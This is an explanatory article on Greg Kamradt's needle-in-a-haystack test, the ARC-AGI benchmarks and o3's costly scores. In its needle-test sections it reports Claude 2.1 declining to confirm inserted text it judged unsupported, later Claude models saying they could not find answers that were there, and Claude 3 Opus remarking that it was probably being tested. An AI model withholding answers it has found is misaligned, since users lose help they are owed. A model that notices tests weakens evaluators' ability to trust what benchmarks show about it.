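# Greg Kamradt on ARC-AGI and measuring progress toward general intelligence

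## Greg Kamradt's career and the "needle in a haystack" test

Greg Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks for general intelligence in AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare systems. The foundation's ARC-AGI series consists of puzzles and, in the newest version, small games that people can solve without specialist knowledge. Many developers first learned of Kamradt's work through his narrower "needle in a haystack" test from November 2023, which measures how reliably a language model can find one fact in a very long text. The test exposed large gaps in two leading models, but within months the best model scored above 99% on a version of it.

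### From business analytics to ARC Prize

Kamradt came to AI from business rather than research. In *I'm a B2B technology entrepreneur & educator*, Kamradt describes starting out in corporate finance at NetApp, a data-storage company, taking a data science course in 2015, and becoming an analyst at the business-software company Salesforce that August. Kamradt left Salesforce as Director of Strategy & Growth, with a team of eight, and became the first business hire at Digits, a financial-technology start-up.

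Kamradt also founded Data Independent, a business built on tutorials. In an interview, MLOps Community's *Greg Kamradt* (2025), Kamradt described making roughly 80 YouTube videos about pandas, a programming library for data analysis, that "went nowhere". In October 2022 Kamradt saw the launch post for LangChain, a library for building applications on top of language models, and found only one tutorial about it on YouTube. The channel had been gaining three or four subscribers a day, but it gained 16 the day after Kamradt's first LangChain video, 25 after the second and 50 after the third. The needle test grew out of this audience's practical questions, above all how to get a model to retrieve the right piece of text.

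In early 2024, Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, recruited Kamradt to help organise an ARC competition, according to AI Engineer's biography *Greg Kamradt*. The AI researcher François Chollet had introduced the benchmark in 2019, and ARC Prize's published history lists contests in 2020, 2022 and 2023, none of whose winners scored above 30%. Knoop and Chollet launched ARC Prize in June 2024 with a $1 million prize pool. Kamradt and Bryan Landers ran it day to day as co-leads, and about 1,400 teams submitted 17,000 entries, but none won the $600,000 grand prize. On 8 January 2025, ARC Prize (2025) announced that the project would become a nonprofit foundation, with Kamradt as president and a board member alongside Knoop and Chollet, who had fully funded the project until then.

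Sources differ on whether Kamradt is a founder of the ARC Prize Foundation. The start-up programme Y Combinator lists him as "Founder/President" on its page *ARC Prize Foundation*, which also credits the founding to Knoop and Chollet. The foundation's own team page and the January 2025 announcement give the title of co-founder only to Knoop and Chollet. Kamradt is best described as an early organiser who became the foundation's first president. He is also a co-author of its technical reports, the latest of which is *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

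### How the needle test worked

Language models read text in tokens, which are chunks of a word or so. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take in with a single request. Engadget's *Anthropic's ChatGPT rival Claude can now analyze 150,000 words in one prompt* gives Anthropic's conversion of 200,000 tokens to about 150,000 words, or more than 500 pages, which makes a token about three quarters of an English word.

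In November 2023 companies were competing on the size of the context window. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000, but a model could not necessarily use all the text it accepted. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* acknowledged that Claude had sometimes missed information midway through a text with earlier long windows, and said the update improved its ability to "properly use this full context, without making mistakes". Kamradt told MLOps Community that some posts on Twitter were claiming the opposite about long context, and that nobody seemed to be checking. His reaction was "Let's just go and test this thing." As a data analyst, he already pictured the result as a heat map, with the length of the text along one side and the position of the fact along the other.

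Researchers had previously hidden passkeys in repetitive filler text, but Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham. The code page, *Needle In A Haystack*, describes three steps: placing a stray statement (the needle) somewhere in a long text (the haystack), asking the model to retrieve it, and repeating this at many positions and text lengths. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". Kamradt asked the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is, and it had to answer from the supplied text alone.

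Kamradt tested GPT-4 on 8 November 2023, using a grid of 15 document lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 needle depths, from the top of the document to the bottom, for 225 cells in all. In the cell at 100,000 tokens and 50% depth, the haystack was about 75,000 words of Graham's essays, and the 21-word needle sat some 50,000 tokens in. The needle made up about one word in 3,600. GPT-4 received the whole text with the question, and a second instance of GPT-4 graded the answer against the needle. At the longer lengths Kamradt ran the test twice and averaged the scores, so a cell with one answer at 100% and another at 30% would get 65%.

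Each cell reflects only one or two attempts, so a single bad cell could be bad luck. A group of neighbouring cells that fail together is stronger evidence of a real weakness.

### What Kamradt found in 2023

Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show 27 of GPT-4's scores below 100%, seven of them at zero. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, scores dropped when the document was longer than 73,000 tokens and the needle was between 7% and 50% of the way down. GPT-4 found a needle at the very start of the document at every length tested.

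Two reruns of the test got different results. At the AI-monitoring company Arize, Dhinakaran and Jolley (2024), in *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, replaced the sandwich with a random number that changed on every run, and searched the output for that number instead of having a second model grade it. Their GPT-4 grid looked much like Kamradt's. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, in *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, kept Kamradt's needle and essays, tested lengths from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, and got the right answer every time. The weak region was probably real, but its edges were less sharp than they look on a coloured grid.

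On 21 November Kamradt tested Claude 2.1, this time at 35 lengths and 35 depths, up to the full 200,000 tokens. It did much worse, with 27% accuracy overall. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* describes the first losses at about 24,000 tokens and a steep drop above 90,000. Accounts differ on where in the document Claude did worst. The blogger Nils Durner quotes Kamradt as reporting that recall near the bottom deteriorated from about 90,000 tokens, whereas Dhinakaran and Jolley read the same chart as showing that recall generally improved towards the bottom.

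The 27% is an average over Kamradt's particular test grid, not the chance of recovering a fact from a random place in a long text. He spaced the 35 depths for Claude along an S-shaped curve that crowds them towards the two ends, so only seven fall in the middle half of the document. The horizontal axes of the two charts also do not quite match, because the companies count tokens differently. Durner calculates that GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens would be about 151,000 by Anthropic's count.

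### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded within weeks. The programmer Simon Willison described the response on 6 December in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023). He reports that the company added one line to the end of the prompt so that Claude's answer began "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context". Accuracy on Anthropic's evaluation rose from 27% to 98%.

Anthropic said it had trained Claude 2.1 on long, realistic documents to avoid unsupported answers, and a remark about sandwiches in the middle of an essay on start-ups looks unsupported. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes another of Anthropic's examples, in which researchers slipped a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text and Claude would not confirm the holiday when asked. Claude also did better when the needle belonged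 to the surrounding essay.

Dhinakaran and Jolley independently tested the line added to the prompt, which was about ten words long. They could not reproduce the 98% result, but the line reduced Claude's misses from 165 to 74.

Anthropic's explanation seems broadly right, and it identifies a real flaw in the test: Kamradt's grading could not distinguish between failing to find the sentence and finding it but declining to vouch for it. But the explanation does not make the 27% figure wrong, because someone who asked Claude 2.1 an ordinary question in November 2023, without knowing the trick, would have got something close to the behaviour Kamradt measured. Adding the extra line also tells the model that a single sentence contains the answer, which real users often do not know.

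### From outside check to standard exhibit

Anthropic then adopted the test, and its *Claude 3 Model Card*, the technical document for its next generation of models, reports a more demanding version. For each prompt, the company drew one of 30 needle-and-question pairs at random. It added a second haystack of Wikipedia, legal, financial and medical texts, and ran 20 variations at each combination of length and depth. It also kept the helpful line in the prompt. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model, averaged 99.4% overall and 98.3% at 200,000 tokens. Claude 2.1, which had earlier scored 27%, now averaged 94.5%. At 200,000 tokens it scored 92.7%, beating the two smaller Claude 3 models, which scored 91.4% and 91.9%.

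Opus sometimes detected that it was being tested. In one case, it correctly quoted a needle about the best pizza toppings, then added that the sentence looked out of place among essays on programming and start-ups and might be a joke or a test of its attention. Anthropic warned that the task was contrived and that this could become a limitation as models improved, but it kept using the test. Its *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* also reports near-perfect recall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

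Toolmakers copied the design even sooner. LlamaIndex's *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task* credits Kamradt's post and uses an Uber annual report of about 290,000 tokens, longer than either model's context window.

By late 2024, the test could distinguish between models only at extreme lengths. In the single-needle part of *Needle Threading* (2024), GPT-4o scored at least 99.8% at every length that fit in its context window. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100% on the shorter inputs but 30% on the longest. The claim that leading models score near 100% therefore held at the lengths Kamradt had used, but not near the far end of the new million-token windows.

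### One fact, and the same words

A larger problem was that high scores made it easy to conclude too much. Real applications usually need to find several facts in a document and then process them. In March 2024 LangChain published an extension of Kamradt's code. *Multi Needle in a Haystack* (Gola, 2024) describes the results for GPT-4 with one, three and ten needles, each naming a secret ingredient of the perfect pizza. Recall fell as the number of needles rose. In one run with ten needles in 24,800 tokens, GPT-4 named only the last four ingredients in the text. It began missing needles near the start of the document at around 25,000 tokens, compared with 73,000 in Kamradt's single-needle run.

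Gola then added a very simple reasoning step, asking for the first letter of each ingredient, and scores dropped again. The test was repeated only three times on one model, so the exact figures matter less than the direction. According to AI Engineer, Kamradt's project has since added both multiple facts and chained reasoning.

The other main criticism is that Kamradt's question and needle share the phrase "the best thing to do in San Francisco", so a model can succeed by matching words. A later benchmark, NoLiMa, removes that shortcut. One of its questions asks which character has been to Helsinki, but the needle says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki. This makes the test harder, but it also mixes recall with general knowledge, because 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs need an outside fact of this kind.

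Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), by Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber, tried to separate the two. Chroma builds retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in long context windows performing poorly, though it published its code. *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote eight needles for each question, all containing the answer, in wording that ranged from close to the question to distant from it. They measured the distance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, by computing how nearly each needle's list pointed in the same direction as the question's. For the Graham essays, this similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 would be an identical direction.

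On short inputs, the stronger models handled every needle, even those worded least like the question. As the irrelevant text grew, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for needles with less similar wording. Only the irrelevant text changed, so the added length must have caused the drop. This is the best evidence that Kamradt's original pairing of needle and question made models released after 2023 look more capable than they were.

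Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences that nearly answer the question. If the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, which resembles the earlier trouble with Claude 2.1, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences than when the essays kept their logical flow, and Chroma does not know why.

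In its needle experiments on wording, Chroma found that the needle's position had no notable effect. These newer models still did worse as length increased, but they did not show the weak region in the first half of the document that was the most striking feature of Kamradt's 2023 heat map for GPT-4.

Chroma also ran a test closer to ordinary use, with 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once with the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with an extract of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did significantly better with the extract. Letting models reason at length before answering raised both scores but did not close the gap.

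Other successors changed the task. In AbsenceBench, also from 2025, a model receives a text and a copy with pieces missing, and must identify what was removed. Willison reproduces some of the scores, including Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95.4% on sequences, 87.3% on poetry and only 30.9% on changes to computer code. A more recent study, summarised in The Prompt Index's *Long-Context Reality Check*, scatters several facts through about two million tokens of Balzac's novels and compares a plain prompt with one that tells the model not to guess. This comparison addresses how much the score depends on a model's willingness to answer, a question Anthropic raised in its 2023 reply.

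Kamradt is relaxed about all this. When MLOps Community asked him in 2025 whether the needle test had led him to ARC, he called it "a fun bullet point on my journey" that had earned a few retweets. He said many benchmarks "had their place and then were phased out because they did their ...". He gave the example of ImageNet, the image collection that helped set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and said nobody reports on it today.

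## General intelligence as the gap between what people and AI find easy

Readers need a theory of intelligence to interpret ARC-AGI scores, because the scores' meaning depends on what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). They didn't need one for the needle test, which measured a single skill. Kamradt set out the foundation's definition on 3 September 2026 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: a system counts as AGI if it can learn any skill people can learn, and do so "as efficiently as a human can".

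### The definition and the argument built on it

The definition goes back to Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* quotes the formal version, which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalising the tasks require. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. In the conference talk *Measuring AGI*, Kamradt (2025) uses Chollet's summary of the definition, "skill acquisition efficiency".

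Chollet's formula makes intelligence a matter of degree and sets no pass mark. The foundation adds one by taking people as the standard, because humans are, in Kamradt's words, "the one proof point of general intelligence that we know about". The argument that AI has fallen short of AGI then needs three claims:

- General intelligence is the ability to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.
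- A system lacks that ability if it fails at tasks that ordinary people pick up quickly, without special knowledge.
- ARC-AGI tasks are of this kind: ordinary people can solve them and AI cannot.

Failing such tasks is evidence that a system is not AGI, but passing one set of them does not prove that it is, since no finite test covers "any skill". In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* (July 2025), Kamradt said that ARC-AGI-1 shows an AI can generalise within a narrow domain, "but we do not claim this is AGI". He also gave a second definition, which he called observational: AGI arrives when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. The September 2026 post likewise does not treat success on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, even though GPT-6 Astra had just done extremely well on it.

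### ARC-AGI-1: a rule from a few examples

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a paper Kamradt co-wrote, describes the format of the original puzzles. The solver typically sees two to five demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and cells come in up to ten colours. The solver then has to draw the correct output for a new input grid.

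One simple rule from the paper is "objects fall down", and a puzzle might use it as follows. In the first pair, a red cell near the top of a black grid falls to the bottom of its column. In the second, a blue bar two cells wide drops from the middle row to the bottom row in one piece. In the third, a yellow cell falls until it lands on a grey cell. The test grid has a green bar, three cells wide, above a single grey cell on the bottom row. In the correct answer, the whole bar rests on the grey cell, one row above the bottom.

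A solver needs very little knowledge for this. It has to treat the three green cells as one object, or it would let the two unsupported ones drop to the floor. The foundation calls such basic assumptions core knowledge, following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Kamradt lists four kinds: simple counting, basic geometry, recognising objects, and recognising that some things act with a purpose. Chollet and colleagues note in their report on the 2025 competition that children typically have them before the age of four. The puzzles are restricted to core knowledge for fairness, because a puzzle in English would partly measure how much English the solver had already seen.

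### ARC-AGI-2: harder puzzles and a proper human study

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI for about five years, until OpenAI's o3 and other reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made rapid progress in late 2024. The benchmark's designers also had other reasons for replacing it. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mainly by brute-force search through possible programs. Nearly half of the tasks could therefore be solved with computing power and little insight. Four contests had also reused the same 100 hidden tasks and reported roughly 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little information about them. And the evidence that people could do those tasks came from two testers, who scored 97% and 98%.

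ARC-AGI-2, launched on 24 March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in a task. In one example, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each into its matching hole. Participants took 2.7 minutes on average.

The human study involved 407 people in supervised sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. They were paid $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task advanced only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two attempts. Chollet and colleagues report that each task in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two members of the public. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background were not clearly related to performance, which supports the claim that the tasks do not depend on expertise.

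"Easy for humans" is still a generous description. Participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, and Kamradt gave Scientific American the same figure for the average person. He added that the pooled answers of five to ten people would contain a correct solution to every task. So the 100% often quoted for humans describes a group, not a typical individual. The study shows that untrained people can do these tasks in minutes, but not that nearly everyone can do nearly all of them.

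At first, AI scored far below even the 66%. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and Chollet and colleagues regard anything under 5% as mostly noise. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The best AI now scores well above the average participant on this kind of puzzle.

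### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

A grid puzzle presents all the relevant information at once. Kamradt argued in *Measuring AGI* that a test of human-like intelligence has to be interactive, so that the solver must find things out. Games suit this purpose, but he objected that in earlier benchmarks, developers knew the Atari games in advance and could build their own understanding into the system, so part of the intelligence it showed came from them. AI had already mastered 50 known games with enormous amounts of training, but Kamradt wanted to see it beat 100 games that neither the system nor its developers had seen.

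ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, is the result. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with a handful of keys and, in some games, the option of clicking on a cell. The player learns neither the rules nor the goal. The prompt for AI models says only that they are playing a game and should win. The foundation names four abilities that the games require:

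- exploration, or acting in order to get information;
- modelling, which means turning observations into a picture of how the game works and what will happen next;
- goal-setting, which here includes working out what winning consists of;
- planning and execution, including changing course when something unexpected happens.

The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The foundation tested 414 candidate games with 486 people. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they encountered it. Many games had six or more successful players.

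Scores depend on how many actions a player takes as well as on whether it finishes. For each completed level,

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If that number is 20 and the AI takes 40, its efficiency is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25%. If it takes 25, it scores 64%. The squaring is meant to keep blind trial and error from earning much. In the paper's example, an AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%. In official runs that AI would score zero, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions.

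Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model can earn some extra credit for beating the baseline, up to 1.15 times human efficiency. The paper's text and formula differ on whether to square that limit, but a game's total score cannot exceed 100% either way.

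The standard was tougher at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a baseline set by the second-best of ten first-time players, with no extra credit for beating it. The median is fairer, but it still leaves out everyone who failed the level, so a person chosen at random would score below 100%.

Counting actions also captures only part of Chollet's definition. It measures how much experience the system needs inside the game, but not what it learned in training. Kamradt acknowledged this when an audience member asked about efficiency. He would prefer to measure energy and the amount of training data, but outsiders cannot get either figure for closed models, so the foundation uses proxies.

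### Is learning the right thing to measure?

On its page, the foundation cites a popular definition of AGI, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, and calls it a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. It objects that developers can "buy" skill with enough training data. A company could train a system on one occupation after another until it covered most of the economy, and the system might still fail at an occupation it hadn't been trained for.

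That is a good reason to distinguish the two ideas, but the economic definition is still suitable for some purposes. Someone who wants to know how AI will affect employment has little reason to care whether a system acquired its skills efficiently. *A Definition of AGI* offers another approach, a quantifiable framework based on matching human cognitive abilities.

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell raised a more basic doubt on Science Friday's *What Is AGI*, saying that the term AGI assumes humans have something like general intelligence, "which I think is not really true". On this view, people have specific kinds of intelligence suited to their environments. If Mitchell is right, ARC-AGI can still compare AI with people, but people are one particular kind of mind, and "general" is too broad a word for what it measures. Kamradt's position partly allows for this, since he told the same conference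 audience that tasks humans cannot do are "a bit out of scope".

### Theorems and simple games

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about covering the edges of a network with loops. Yet *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games as 7.78%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled and blames the test setup. It seems strange to say that a system that does original mathematics lacks general intelligence because it does badly at puzzles the public can solve.

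Kamradt had addressed this kind of case before it arose. He calls such a profile "spiky intelligence", and contrasts what exceptional people can do with what the average person can do. He says other benchmarks hire the best people in the world to write "PhD++" problems, whereas ARC Prize looks at "the floor". When ARC-AGI-2 came out, he wrote that tasks easy for people reveal gaps that do not close just because models get bigger (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The ARC-AGI-3 paper explains that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly, as is true of mathematics but much less so of an unfamiliar game.

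This was a reasonable account of the summer's results, but the mismatch did not last. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility at the time that the low scores were "just a fleeting artifact" that better memory would remove, and by September GPT-6 Astra had passed the human baseline in one of ARC Prize's two setups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December the foundation itself linked that year's mathematical proofs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. July's scores showed a real failure under particular conditions, but they were weak evidence that some separate, general kind of intelligence was missing.

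### Reading the grid

A person playing ARC-AGI-3 sees a picture, while a language model receives thousands of numbers that stand for colours. Models could therefore struggle partly because they have difficulty perceiving the game, in which case a low score would be weak evidence of how well they learn.

The foundation's main answer is an experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a Duke University harness, the software that feeds a model its task and passes on its actions. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concludes that perception was not the obstacle, because the same model succeeded through the same interface once it had the right strategy.

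The experiment is less decisive than that. The Duke harness lets the model run code on its record of past frames, and code can pick out shapes and track changes, which is much of the perception needed here. Zeng and colleagues, who built a different harness, treat turning the raw grid into objects as one of two problems to solve, along with working out the rules. Better evidence came later, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the setup without such tools. A strong model can clearly read the format, though the format may have lowered the scores of weaker models.

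Chollet made a broader defence on X, The Decoder reports, arguing that anyone who believes AGI is possible must expect it to solve ARC-AGI-3 unaided, because ordinary people do. This seems right about a finished AGI, but it does not explain why a current model fails.

### A target that moves

ARC Prize does set a new test whenever AI passes the old one, as critics charge, and the foundation acknowledges this. Its paper calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target". Kamradt's observational definition also moves the target, because the test it sets is the search for new problems that humans can solve.

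This is honest, because each version has its own fixed tasks that people must be able to solve. But if designers look for tasks that people can do and current AI cannot, a low initial score partly reflects how well they looked. How long the gap lasts is more informative. On ARC-AGI-1 it lasted about five years, while AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in a year and a half. Asked in mid-2025 how long ARC-AGI-3 would take to saturate, Kamradt said he was "counting in years". GPT-6 Astra beat its human baseline a little over five months after the benchmark launched.

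Kamradt also admits in his September post that the foundation had wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could finish. Once a frontier model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

The foundation had begun work on a fourth version by March 2026 and planned a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). Faisal reports a target of early 2027 for ARC-AGI-4 and describes its subject as the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* likewise describes it as a test of open-ended innovation. Kamradt's September post also mentions that topic, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

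Kamradt does not say there whether the new tasks must still be easy for people, a requirement that is harder to meet when the tasks call for invention. The foundation says on its page that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, but that is a claim about humanity as a whole. Most people never make a scientific discovery, let alone in a 90-minute session at a testing centre. If ARC-AGI-4 calls for ideas that only a few gifted people could have, it becomes another "PhD++" test, and an AI's failure on it would no longer show that the AI lacks an ability ordinary people have.

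Small inventions might avoid the problem. Ordinary people improvise tools and make up rules for games, and a designer could test this in an unfamiliar setting where no known method works. Scoring would be harder, because ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed goals and a good invention may be one the designer did not foresee. The designer could still use the version 3 rule of giving each task to ten members of the public and keeping it only if at least two succeed.

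## The o3 result and cost as part of a score

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks at one setting and 87.5% at another, which used about 170 times as much computation. Both scores were correct, but either one is incomplete without the amount of computation used. A technical report that Kamradt co-wrote had made this point about scores in general two weeks earlier. ARC Prize has required a measure of efficiency with every score since o3.

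### Why one system can have several scores

An ordinary language model starts answering immediately, while a reasoning model such as o3 first writes a long chain of thought, in which it can try an idea, spot a mistake and start again. Researchers call the computation a system uses while answering "test-time compute", to distinguish it from the computation used in training. The operator can increase test-time compute by letting the model write a longer chain of thought or by having it try the same problem many times.

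Test-time compute can also go into a search that runs outside the model. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. His software ran them on the puzzle's demonstration pairs, whose correct outputs are known, and had GPT-4o repair the most promising failures. It then chose a program based on how well the program reproduced those pairs, and used it to produce the answer. This method scored 43% on the semi-private set, the unpublished tasks that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models.

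*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a system like Greenblatt's could reach 85% if it worked through about 100 million programs per task. Running it on 100 tasks would cost several million dollars, or at least $20,000 per task. The report, which Kamradt co-wrote, concludes that it is "no longer possible to assign a score to an approach", only to an approach together with a compute budget. The 100 million figure extrapolates a long way from runs with thousands of programs and could be badly off, but the argument holds as long as more searching raises the score.

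### The o3 preview

ARC Prize's *Blog* dates that report to 6 December 2024. On 20 December Kamradt appeared for ARC Prize in the last of OpenAI's "12 Days of OpenAI" broadcasts, with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its head of research, Mark Chen. They presented the results of an unreleased model, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the details. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation had tested the model at two levels of compute:

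| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Estimated cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | about $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 |

On each puzzle, the expensive setting took 1,024 samples, or separate tries, instead of six. Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings on the semi-private tasks, so the individual tries were no longer. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 settled on an answer. The extra samples raised the score by about 12 points and cost roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

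The foundation's written analysis is in the first person and seems to be by Chollet. In a review of the 2025 competition for ARC Prize (2025), Knoop credits Chollet with the analysis's best-known line, a test for AGI almost identical to the "observational" definition Kamradt gave the following year.

Chollet thought o3 was a real breakthrough. OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In his account, an ordinary language model stores many small programs and retrieves whichever one fits the prompt, but cannot combine them into a new program for a new problem. He guessed that o3 created new programs by searching through possible chains of thought, using a second model to evaluate which were promising.

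He was equally clear that o3 was not AGI. It still failed some very easy tasks, and even at high compute it failed about 9% of the public tasks. It also wrote its "programs" in ordinary language, so unlike Greenblatt's system, it could not run them to see whether they worked. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

The cheaper run is the better evidence for a breakthrough. ARC Prize's public leaderboard capped spending at $10,000, and the best earlier entry under that cap, by Jeremy Berman, had scored 53.6%. The cheaper run scored 22 points higher under the same cap, which is hard to attribute to spending. The 87.5% score is weaker evidence because the foundation estimated that a brute-force search with GPT-4o might have reached 85% with enough money.

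### Training on ARC tasks

OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of its 400 tasks, which ARC Prize disclosed at the time. This was not cheating, because the foundation publishes those tasks so that people and systems can learn the format, competitors use them too, and each hidden task follows a different rule. But the training makes the comparison with GPT-4o's 5% unfair, and the size of its effect is unknown because ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without it.

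Chollet and colleagues treat a score as overfit if the public and semi-private results differ by more than ten points. o3's results differed by seven points at low compute and four at high. This is some evidence that o3 was not relying on memorised answers, though the check would not detect a general benefit from having practised this kind of puzzle.

ARC Prize later described the training less precisely, saying that o3 trained on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which has 1,000 tasks. If that were literally true and no hidden tasks had leaked, o3 would have seen at least 350 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, and only the semi-private scores would be very meaningful. The original wording is more specific and probably right.

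### What the run cost

The dollar figures are estimates. OpenAI had not put the preview on sale, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens the preview used by another model's price. The foundation switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025 and to o3-pro's price, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025.

The third row of the table seems not to have been updated since March. At $80 per million tokens, 111 million tokens would cost $8,880, or $22 a task, but the listed $66,772 works out to about $600 per million. At that price, the high-compute run on the semi-private tasks would have cost $3.4 million, as much as the hypothetical brute-force search in the 2024 report. Even the low-compute run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit for being ranked.

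ARC Prize's cost estimate for the same run varied more than sevenfold depending on which price list it used. The token counts are more reliable, and they support the 170-fold difference between the two settings regardless of price.

### Comparing o3 with people

o3 scored 87.5%, above the 85% that ARC Prize had set as the target for its grand prize. Chollet described it as "arguably approaching human-level performance" on ARC-AGI. The human figures are too imprecise for a much more exact comparison. The 98% on ARC Prize's leaderboard was one tester's score, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out, and it came from a different set of 100 tasks than o3's. Chollet and colleagues cite a New York University study in which 99% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of ten online workers.

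ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task, while o3 cost $27 a task at low compute and $4,560 at high compute. The foundation correctly predicted that AI would become competitive with human work on cost "within a fairly short timeline".

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The model OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the model's scores on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks as 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

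The 23-point gap does not show that the December score was wrong, because OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. Customers therefore could not buy the system that had made the headlines. The released model had less test-time compute, could also take in images, and had extra tuning for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, though it had probably seen some of them online. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear from the gap how much the preview had gained from its ARC training.

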